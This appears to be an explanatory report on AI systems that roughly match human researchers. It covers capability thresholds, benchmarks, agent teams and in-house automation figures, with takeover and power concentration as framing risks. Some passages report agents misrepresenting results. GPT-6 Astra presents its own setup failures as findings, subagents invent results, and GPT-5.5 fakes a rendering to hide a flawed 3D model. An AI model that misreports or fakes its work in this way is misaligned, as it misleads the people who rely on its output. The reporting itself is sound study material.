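# AI that roughly matches human researchers one for one: the regime between weaker and far stronger AI, and what it means for forecasting risk

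## What it means for AI to match human researchers, and what lies in between

Artificial intelligence research and development (AI R&D) is the work of designing, training and testing AI models. Human researchers once did all of this work, but AI models now do a growing part of it, especially writing code. Developers who use a model this way run many copies at once, called *instances*, each with its own task and context (the text and files it works from). At *per-instance parity*, one instance does about as much research, of the same quality, as one capable human researcher. The *intermediate regime* is the period around that point, when instances are better than human researchers at some tasks and worse at others, but are cheaper, faster and far more numerous.

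The period matters mainly because of two dangers. *Takeover* means that AIs gain control over humanity's future against the will of humans. *Power concentration* means that a small group of people gains power that others can no longer check. Many arguments about both have long started from AI far more capable than any human. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that accounts of AI building AI have often focused on dramatic scenarios of rapid and full automation. It cites the computer scientist I. J. Good, who predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 1964.

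*Intermediate Superintelligence*, a GPT-4-era essay by Steve Newman on Second Thoughts, uses its title for the point at which AI starts to modestly exceed humans at almost all economically meaningful tasks, which is slightly above per-instance parity. Newman cared about the period that starts there for two reasons. Humans must know how to manage systems smarter than themselves by the time it begins. Much of the critical safety work will also probably happen during it, when capable AIs can help and misbehaviour is serious enough to prompt action but, he hoped, not beyond repair. He expected this period to be messy and to last years, if not decades. He also thought that AI could go from incompetent to highly competent at a given task within one model generation. These two views are consistent only if research contains many tasks of very different difficulty, so that AI masters them one after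 another, as he assumed.

The related term "cyborg period" refers to a time when humans and AIs have different strengths and a team of both outperforms either alone. Chess and go each had such a period, which lasted until human partners could no longer improve on the programs' play. People who use the term expect these periods to come at different times in different domains, and perhaps not at all in some. They think the periods could be pivotal even if short, because human–AI teams will have more power than humans had before and can still change course. That power could also widen the gap between the people who have it and everyone else.

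### Five attributes inside "human-level"

The phrase "human-level AI" conflates quality of work per instance, cost, speed, number of copies, and coordination. An AI can be far ahead of human researchers on one of these and far behind them on another.

*Quality* is how good one instance's work is, regardless of cost or time. Small differences in quality can compound. In Newman's example, a weak programmer plans twice as many steps as necessary and takes twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. Choosing which human to use as the standard is harder because, as Keep the Future Human points out, people differ enormously in their ability at any given task. People use "human-level" both for an AI that equals the median researcher at a leading company and for a more capable one that equals the best researcher there.

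"Human-level AI" can mean AI that matches human ability at any price, or AI that does so for about what a human costs. *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, illustrates the difference with an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. The first meaning matters for predicting how people will react to such a system, or whether it would acquire resources illicitly. The second matters for predicting effects on the labour market and an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven acceleration compresses years of AI progress into months or less. In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, Grace (2015) thought the costly version could plausibly arrive years before the affordable one, and complained that people imagine the two events as one because they lack separate words for them.

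*Speed* is how much work an instance does in a day, and published figures for it often include other factors. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine AI researchers that each run 50 times faster than a human. That 50 includes a factor of three for working around the clock, plus an allowance for smoother coordination and for handing easy work to weaker models. Reading it as raw thinking speed therefore overstates that speed by a factor of more than three.

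*Number* is how many instances a developer can run at once, which depends on its *inference compute*, the computing power it uses to run models rather than train them. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* separates the question of how many digital workers there could be from how fully each can replace a person. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) presented five researchers from leading AI companies with a scenario in which 30 digital copies with the same skills replace each employee, and each copy thinks 30 times faster. Because number and speed multiply, this gives 900 times the labour with no gain in quality.

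How much of that labour turns into progress depends on *coordination*. Trammell (2026) explains the difficulty in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but two research teams with double the resources might produce the same paper, and the second copy is nearly worthless. Greenblatt and Lifland include a penalty of this kind. In their comparison, a fivefold increase in staff, from 800 to 4,000, multiplies useful labour by about 5^0.7, or 3.1, while a further fiftyfold increase, to 200,000, multiplies it by about 50^0.3, or 3.2. They guessed the exponents and chose them to be fairly harsh on large workforces. They also mention, but assume away, the possibility that AIs could match any individual researcher and still do worse than a group of researchers, because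 copies of one model think alike and miss ideas that a mixed group would find.

AIs also have advantages over human researchers. A human team can get stuck waiting for the one person who understands some part of the project, whereas a developer can clone the AI instance that has the knowledge. Newman thought that this, along with tireless focus and faster communication, might make AIs several times more productive than people of equal intelligence and experience. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like* argues that most people miss these collective advantages (copying, merging and scaling) because they ask only how smart an individual model will be.

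The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made similar distinctions in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, he described three kinds of superintelligence: a speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster, a collective one consists of many smaller intellects, and a quality one can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Only the quality kind requires any single mind to be better than a human's.

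### Parity of one instance and parity of the whole

Per-instance parity compares one AI instance with one human researcher on quality and speed. It leaves out cost, the number of instances and how well they coordinate, so it doesn't determine how much a whole research effort produces. A useful measure of the whole effort is the *effective workforce*, which is the number of human researchers it would take to match the combined output of a developer's running instances.

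In a hypothetical example, a company employs 1,000 researchers and runs 50,000 AI instances, each of which does a tenth as much useful research as one person. Together, the instances would equal 5,000 researchers. If three-fifths of their work is wasted because they duplicate each other or produce pieces that do not fit together, they still equal 2,000 researchers, twice the human staff, even though each instance is far below parity. A rival company, also with 1,000 researchers, has a model that does the work of twenty of them but is so expensive that the company can run only one instance. That instance is far above per-instance parity but adds the equivalent of only 2% to the staff.

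This arithmetic assumes that research comes in interchangeable units and that enough weak workers can supply any of them. *Does AI speed up research?* illustrates the problem with a drawing of a human and a cheap robot picking apples from two trees. The robot can reach only the low branches. Each has picked four apples so far, but the robot has almost run out of apples it can reach, while the human has many left. A second robot would not help. Similarly, if some step in research is out of reach for every instance, 50,000 instances will produce a great deal of easy research and then stop. More instances can make up for lower quality only where the work divides into parts that a single instance can do.

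An AI instance can match a human researcher and still be less useful to a company, because it needs chips that could otherwise run experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if experiments are the bottleneck, and the AI's ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, the company should run zero copies. The warning about displaced experiments is right, but zero goes too far because it assumes that extra labour of equal quality is worth nothing. Forethought's interviewees agreed that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck, but thought that abundant AI labour could probably draw significantly more insight from the same amount of compute.

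### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra has proposed a set of thresholds for a whole sector of work. They depend on how much the sector's output would fall if all the humans disappeared, and how much it would fall if all the machines did.

In farming, removing the humans has always meant losing 100% of output, since tractors and harvesters do not run farms by themselves. Removing the machines would also cut output, probably by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, and each is worth much less without the other.

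Cotra calls the first threshold *adequacy*. AIs reach it in a sector when they could still make some progress, however slow, without the humans. They reach *parity* when removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the humans would, and *supremacy* when removing the humans would raise output. Chess programs have already reached supremacy, since a human who teams up with one makes its play worse unless they defer to it on every move.

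*Y*(*H*, *A*) denotes progress with humans and AIs together, *Y*(*H*, 0) progress with humans alone, and *Y*(0, *A*) progress with AIs alone.

- Adequacy: *Y*(0, *A*) > 0
- Parity: *Y*(0, *A*) > *Y*(*H*, 0)
- Supremacy: *Y*(0, *A*) > *Y*(*H*, *A*)

The parity condition takes this simple form because both losses are measured from the same joint output, which cancels out when they are compared. In another invented example, humans and AIs together produce 100, humans alone produce 30, and AIs alone produce 10. Losing the humans would reduce output by 90 and losing the AIs would reduce it by 70, so the sector is past adequacy but short of parity.

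AI research could reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because a company would have to hand its research over to AIs to find out, and no company would bother when AIs could barely do it. When she wrote, Cotra guessed that AI research had not reached adequacy, and that giant teams of agents without humans would get stuck within weeks. But she was not sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing horrendous code might still advance the frontier a bit over years.

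Cotra defines parity for a whole sector, including all its people and chips, rather than for a single AI instance. The company with 50,000 weak instances would be past sector-wide parity if those instances could manage every necessary step, while the company with one brilliant instance would be far short of it. A developer could even reach parity by buying more chips, without improving its model. Cotra expects humans to remain better at many important subtasks when AI research first reaches parity. The "full automation" milestone she proposed earlier, at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, therefore lies somewhat beyond parity.

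Other forecasters use similar tests. *What's going on in AI?* (2026), a letter from the software company Elicit to its investors, describes parity as the time when laboratories would rather fire all their human researchers than give up all their AIs, and gives early 2030 as Cotra's date. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a version for coding alone, in which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, which could be true even if losing the engineers would seriously harm the company.

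Cotra applies the thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production. The second covers the chips, factories and power plants that AI systems depend on. The distinction matters for takeover because AIs could do all of AI research and still need people to run the power plants. *Self-sufficient AI*, a population of AIs that could maintain itself and grow without any human labour, requires something close to adequacy in production.

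### The two extremes

At the lower end, AI is so much weaker than human researchers that people have to direct its work. An instance may write code quickly, but a human chooses the question, notices when the result makes no sense and decides what to try next. Adding instances helps only as long as there are enough people to direct them.

The upper end is AI far better than any human. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gives the best-known description of AI near this end. He imagines a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of instances run at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, working separately or together as needed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In his scenario, all these attributes arrive together. The intermediate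 regime has the same speed and millions of copies, but each copy is only as good as an ordinary capable researcher.

| Attribute | AI that lags researchers | Intermediate regime | AI far beyond any human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality per instance | Good at set tasks; stalls without human direction | Roughly a capable researcher's overall; better at some tasks, worse at others | Above the best humans at nearly everything |
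| Cost | Low per task, plus the human time for directing and checking | Below a researcher's for comparable work | Possibly very high at first, and worth paying for work no human can do |
| Speed | Fast within a step, then waits for a person | Faster than a researcher, except while experiments run | 10 to 100 times human speed in Amodei's picture, with some of the same waits |
| Number | As many as people can supervise | Far more than the human staff; inference compute sets the limit | Millions in Amodei's picture |
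| Coordination | People divide the work and put it back together | Instances share knowledge easily but duplicate work and may think alike | Instances organise large projects without human help |

### Why the boundaries blur

Real systems do not fit neatly into the table's columns, because AI abilities grow at different rates. Grace pointed out that by the time an AI has every human skill, it will be far better than humans at many of them, as computers already are at arithmetic. So the first AI to meet a strict definition of human-level would look extremely superhuman. AI Impacts considers a looser standard, "competitive with a human", under which a machine may have some superhuman talents and lack some human skills. This is closer to what the intermediate regime means, but AI Impacts finds it hard to pin down, since a company may already pay more for a microscope than for a person, and people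 don't consider microscopes dangerous. The standard has to refer to research as a whole, which requires deciding how much each part of research counts.

Coding and judgement are the clearest case of skills that AI could match at different times. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives them separate milestones. An Automated Coder can replace a project's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the top human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Between those milestones, an instance is more cost-effective than any programmer but poor at deciding what to program. Whether such a model lags researchers or has entered the intermediate regime depends on whether coding or taste limits the project's progress, which can vary between projects.

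The models of 2026 show a similar pattern. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AIs that often complete very large software engineering jobs when the result is easy to check. AIs do less well when goals are unclear and feedback is slow. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the nature of this gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI. Disputes over whether AI has already crossed the threshold often depend on this gap. When the policy writer Dean Ball suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically artificial general intelligence, Cotra disagreed in a January 2026 Planned Obsolescence post and asked for clearer milestones.

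AI can also match professionals on a test without matching them at the job. OpenAI built GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, with the help of hundreds of experts. Soon after its release, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry professionals on it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes that the economic effects of AI still stayed muted, and concludes that the benchmark missed part of what the jobs involve.

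## Controlled tests of AI agents against human researchers, singly and in teams

A fair test of per-instance parity would hand the same research project to one AI instance and to one capable researcher, give both the same time, and ask judges to grade the results without knowing which was which. The experiments so far each give up part of that design, partly because open-ended research takes months and experts need days to grade it. Their results still line up fairly well. When a program can score the result, AI agents now beat researchers on a good many tasks. When a person has to decide whether the research is any good, the agents lose, and in late 2026 they were still losing. (An *agent* here is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can write code, run it and react to what happens. The software around the model is its *scaffold*.)

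### Tasks that a program can score

RE-Bench, which the research organisation METR released in November 2024, shows why any comparison should state its time limit. It consists of seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making low-level code run faster, and a program scores every solution. Wijk and colleagues, who built it, had 61 human experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each, and ran agents on the same problems. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

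The longest budget adds up separate attempts and counts the best one, so 32 human hours means four people who each spend eight hours on the problem. The agents could write and test code more than ten times faster than the experts, which helps explain their early lead, but they benefited much less from extra time. Those models are long obsolete, and the eight-hour crossover no longer applies. The time limit still matters, because an agent could beat researchers over an afternoon and lose to them over a month.

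Agents have improved very quickly on tasks of this kind. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and so isn't a neutral party, collects the public figures in *Automating AI Research*. Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and asks them to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster on average in May 2025. Opus 4.5 reached 16.5 times in November, Opus 4.6 30 times in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview 52 times in April. According to Clark, a human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster.

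The model's 52-fold speed-up is thirteen times the human's 4-fold speed-up, but that ratio means less than it seems to. The human figure depends on the time allowed. A good engineer with a week would get past 4, and how informative the comparison is depends on how far past. Because speed-ups multiply, it also helps to compare them in doublings. A factor of 4 is two doublings and a factor of 52 is a little under six, so by that measure the model got not quite three times as far. The task is also limited to one small program whose running time can be measured, which makes the result about as easy to check as any in research.

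Agents did worse on PostTrainBench, where an agent takes a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anybody can download) and trains it further to raise its benchmark scores. The result is compared with the version produced by the model's developer. In April 2026 the best agents, running on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged 25% to 28%, against 51% for the developers' versions. This comparison favors the humans, since it sets one agent with a fixed time budget against a professional team's finished product.

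Anthropic has also tried agents on alignment research, the study of how to make AI models do what people intend. In a proof of concept that Clark describes, a researcher gave a team of agents a direction and left them to work alone. They had to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its supervisor, which stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The agents found techniques that beat the baseline Anthropic's staff had designed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, class this as a task that a program can score, because the trained model's performance measures how well a technique works. It is closer to real research than the speed-up task, since the agents had to come up with the techniques. But the experiment was fairly small, and when Clark wrote, the method had not carried over to a production model,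 so the high score had not yet led to a useful result.

### Time horizons

METR's *time horizon* puts results from many tasks on a single scale. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by timing people who do it, and then runs a model on the same tasks. The model's chance of success falls as the human time rises, and METR fits a curve to that fall:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

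Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, β is how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The scale measures difficulty in human hours, not how long an agent can keep running.

Clark lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR warned on the same page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

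To estimate *h*, METR needs many tasks near that length, including some the model passes and some it fails. Once a model passes nearly every task in the collection, the curve crosses 50% at a length where there are hardly any tasks, so a few lucky runs or a different way of fitting the curve can change the estimate by many hours. The fitting matters even at shorter lengths. When METR corrected its modelling in March 2026, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%.

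Time horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. In the formula, the ratio between the two horizons is 4^(1/β), so the gap is wide when the curve is flat, meaning the model fails some short tasks and passes some long ones. The 80% figure matters more for handing over a project of many steps. If ten steps in a row each succeed 80% of the time and nothing catches the failures, the whole project succeeds about 11% of the time, compared with about 0.1% if each step succeeds 50% of the time.

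Real projects are more forgiving than that, because researchers and agents notice failures and try again. They notice more often when failures are easy to detect, as they unusually are in METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring. A horizon of 16 hours is therefore good evidence about well-specified software work that takes a person two days, but much weaker evidence about two days of deciding what to do next in a research project.

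### Research that the original authors grade

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test for that part of research. In a *shadow evaluation*, an agent gets the central question of a good unpublished paper, investigates it without seeing the paper, and writes its own. The original authors then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can neither have memorised the findings nor look them up, and its reviewers have spent months on the same question.

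The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the structure and controllability of the personas that language models adopt. The other was about finding a way to detect *distribution shift* in models that make predictions from tables. Distribution shift happens when new data differ systematically from the data a model learned from. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each paper's research question for six days, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 for its own running costs, separate credits for experiments on AI chips, a computer and access to the open web. It could also start subagents (further instances that take over part of the job) and ask AI reviewers to criticise its drafts.

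The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Persona paper | Distribution-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Both reviewers complained that the data and experiments were poorly motivated and that they could barely get through the prose. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the distribution-shift paper, objected that the agent had concluded no signal from inside the model could work after trying a few without success.

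The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. The only technical fault they couldn't fix was a bug in the scaffold, which the team patched. Of the eleven collaborators who were asked about this beforehand and answered, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers also thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

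Both agents' work went wrong after that. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when the first of its three planned methods showed some positive results. The other agent considered six approaches, dropped them all within fourteen hours based on small or synthetic tests, and spent the remaining hundred-plus hours on a paper about why no approach works. An AI reviewer that each agent could consult never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats, and neither started again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

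More time might not have helped the agents much. Kirgis and colleagues point to an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and did not improve, even though they had a scratchpad to record lessons. Human researchers usually understand a problem better after a month than on the first day. If agents don't gain in the same way, the RE-Bench pattern, in which people benefited more from extra hours than agents did, may still hold for current models over longer periods.

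The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading work written by an AI. It is also hard to judge parity from this test because no human worked under the same conditions. The original authors took months and used far more computing power, and a capable researcher given six days and somebody else's question might also have written a paper that reviewers would reject. Kirgis and colleagues answer that the agents had to address only one question from each paper, left resources unused, and were criticized for their choices rather than for doing too few experiments. This is fairly strong evidence that the agents didn't simply run out of time, but it doesn't show what score a person would have received.

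Changing the model made little difference. The team repeated the distribution-shift project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent did better in finding a real dataset to work with, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and again contributed nothing new. The team could not test Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic deliberately limits that model's abilities in frontier AI research. The core team includes people known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They disclose this in the paper, and they recruited co-authors who disagree with them.

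A few AI-written papers have fared better with ordinary reviewers. Sakana submitted three manuscripts by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop in 2025, and one cleared the acceptance threshold. The company Intology reported that ACL, a major language-technology conference, had accepted a paper by Intology's system Zochi, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues give little weight to such successes, since a developer can submit many papers and announce only those accepted. Reviewing is also very inconsistent. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review.

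### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested newer models on shorter tasks taken from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly the background a new employee would, and had one attempt per task without human help.

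Epoch graded the work against the standards it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best-performing models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper cautions that this does not mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, since the requirements they met may be the easy ones, and every piece of work would have had to be revised or discarded. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The experiment could not support that conclusion, and the shadow-evaluation agent made a similar error when it treated a few failed attempts as proof.

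*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 17 November 2026) reported results for those two models and four others. None met Epoch's employee standard, including the two that led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. This answers the easiest objection to the shadow evaluations, that they used models somewhat behind the frontier.

The test was small and took place at one organisation, which writes about AI more than it builds it, and tasks such as graphic design provide little evidence about AI research. The models also faced a stricter standard than human employees, who submit drafts, get comments and try again. In the October round, the models got one attempt. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. That is only one task, but if Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, the remaining set will always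 look difficult for AI, however much of the job AI can already do.

### Why easily checked tasks flatter AI

An agent can make up for poor judgement with many attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 50 independent attempts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Agents are fast and cheap, so 50 attempts may cost less than one attempt by a person. But the extra attempts help only if the successful one can be identified. This is trivial when success can be measured by timing, but if the attempts are 50 draft papers, somebody has to read them.

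Developers also train models on automatic scores. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score, so skills that can be scored reliably get far more practice. Clark notes this caveat about one of his own examples, the low-level code that runs AI chips. Whoever writes an easily checked task has also done some of the research already, by choosing the question and deciding what would count as an answer, so the agent skips the part that proved hardest in the shadow evaluations.

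AI judges don't get around this yet. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation, and human evaluators decide whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Fable 5 met this standard on 16.1% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent eight months earlier. When the organisers tried AI judges instead, the judges scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high. On one project GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive view of a building whose actual 3D model was flawed, which a judge would miss without opening the 3D model.

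Kirgis and colleagues find it interesting that the AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations were harsher. If an AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can produce good research, developers could train AI on its verdicts, and the gap between checkable and uncheckable work might close quickly. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

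Clark replies that most AI research is easily checked work anyway. In his account, the field mostly advances when people scale up part of a working system, see what breaks and find an engineering fix. Many other experiments vary the settings of earlier ones, which an AI can also do. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. So he thinks AI could advance its own development without being very creative, although more slowly than if it were. If he is right, the shadow evaluations measure a skill that AI progress requires only occasionally.

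Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. Two of them go further in an essay for general readers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect quick progress wherever success is easy to verify, such as making existing systems cheaper to run, but they don't expect it to spread to AI research as a whole. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If AI speeds up a share *f* of research a hundredfold and leaves the rest as it was, the whole goes faster by a factor of

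1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/100)

The factor is about 2 when *f* is 50%, about 9 when it is 90%, and about 50 when it is 99%. Clark and his critics disagree mostly about the size of *f*, which none of these experiments measures. It may also change over time, because a company with a huge supply of agents that are good at scored experiments has every reason to replace a researcher's hunch with ten thousand such experiments where it can. That would raise *f* even if the agents' judgement did not improve.

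### Teams of agents

The simplest team is a set of instances that never communicate, with somebody keeping the best result. RE-Bench's longer budgets worked this way, and so does the calculation with 50 attempts. The method for choosing among the results limits how well such a team can do, so this approach suits speed-up tasks much better than writing papers.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, agents under a central coordinator, agents that talk to each other as equals, and a mixture of the last two. They tested 180 configurations across four benchmarks and three families of models, keeping the tools and computing budget the same. On a financial analysis benchmark, where agents can work on different parts of a question at the same time, a team with a coordinator scored about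 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning benchmark, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%. Results on web research fell in between, with agents that talked as equals scoring about 9% higher than a single agent.

Part of the loss comes from overhead. With a fixed budget, every message between agents uses computation that could have gone into the task. Errors also spread. Independent agents amplified errors about 17 times relative to a single agent, while teams with a coordinator that checked the work amplified them about 4 times. Kim and colleagues also found that once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks, adding more agents helped little or not at all, and sometimes did harm.

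The models dated from 2025, the benchmarks had nothing to do with AI research, and there were no human teams for comparison. Equal budgets are also less relevant to a company with spare computing power, which mainly wants to know whether extra agents with extra computation add anything. Still, the distinction between parallel and sequential work applies to research. Agents can easily divide up reading two hundred papers or running forty variants of an experiment, but choosing the next experiment based on the last one is hard to divide. Single agents are weakest at making that choice, so a larger team would mostly do more of what agents can already do.

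The shadow evaluations offer some support for this, though they had no single-agent runs for comparison. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five. The extra instances did not improve the project's direction. The main agents could have given the question to fresh subagents that knew nothing of the failed approaches, but they rarely did. Their AI reviewers found most of the serious flaws but listed them alongside many minor ones, and the main agents treated them all as about equally important.

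Much larger teams now exist. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays Anthropic's account of one engineer asking Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents around the clock for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage and login screen. This suggests that 1,000 instances can work on one product without breaking it, which the 2025 results gave little reason to expect. But an operating system is a favourable case, because programmers have built many of them, the work splits into components, and anyone can check whether the machine starts. The demonstration also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much of the work a team of 50 agents, or a single agent with the same budget, would have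 managed.

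## Observed use: AI research inside AI companies, and agents acting together

Controlled tests cover a few tasks chosen in advance. Only a company's own records can show how much of its daily research is already done by agents, and whether it progresses faster as a result. Anthropic and OpenAI both published some of their records in September 2026. CSET had already complained that almost all the evidence on automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary releases like these. The main exception came in November, when METR reported on eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data.

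### Anthropic's index of who does the work

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a prototype measure of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, it rates work on a scale that Epoch AI developed, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). The top three levels are:

- **AL3, "collaborates".** The AI can do large portions of a task while a person directs it closely.
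- **AL4, "leads".** The AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5, fully autonomous.** The AI identifies a problem, works out what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it.

Anthropic drew its evidence from Slack messages and other internal documents, and its own models rated the work. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so a person was still directing the AI closely in roughly two-thirds of the work. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

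"Leads 26%" does not mean per-instance parity in a quarter of research, because the level is based on who did most of a task, regardless of its difficulty. An agent can qualify by repairing a broken data pipeline from a one-line request or by running a subtle experiment. At AL4 a person has also chosen the task, and the agents in the shadow evaluations went wrong in choosing what to do next.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports two weaknesses that Anthropic acknowledges: companies have no standard method for such measurements, and using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. AI judges had badly overrated agents' freelance work, although judging quality differs from judging who did the work. The written records might also overstate the agents' share, because agents record nearly everything they do, while a researcher may solve a problem on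 a walk and write down one line. These biases affect the level more than the trend, since many would also have affected the February figure. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to attribute to a lenient judge, unless the judge or the records changed a lot in between.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its own software in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The Decoder used a higher number in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The amount of code had grown about eightfold. Anthropic conceded that this "almost certainly" overstated the gain in productivity, and the median answer in a staff survey was a fourfold gain. Claude's share of the code is also a weak measure of its share of the research, because an agent can write a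 thousand lines where a careful programmer would have written two hundred.

### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under a person's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company judged that it had met the goal using its own measurements, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

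OpenAI's claim is about what its system can do, whereas Anthropic's index is about how much of the work its system does. Nobody can tell from the two announcements which company has automated more. Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale of automation levels, while OpenAI used Epoch AI's classification of research activities, so the results can't be compared.

At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use used agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference per day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days this would come to $150,000, about as much as a salary. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. These sums show that agents are more than a minor part of the work at OpenAI. They don't prove that the agents' work is worth that much, because OpenAI pays less than its list price and individual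 researchers presumably don't pay at all.

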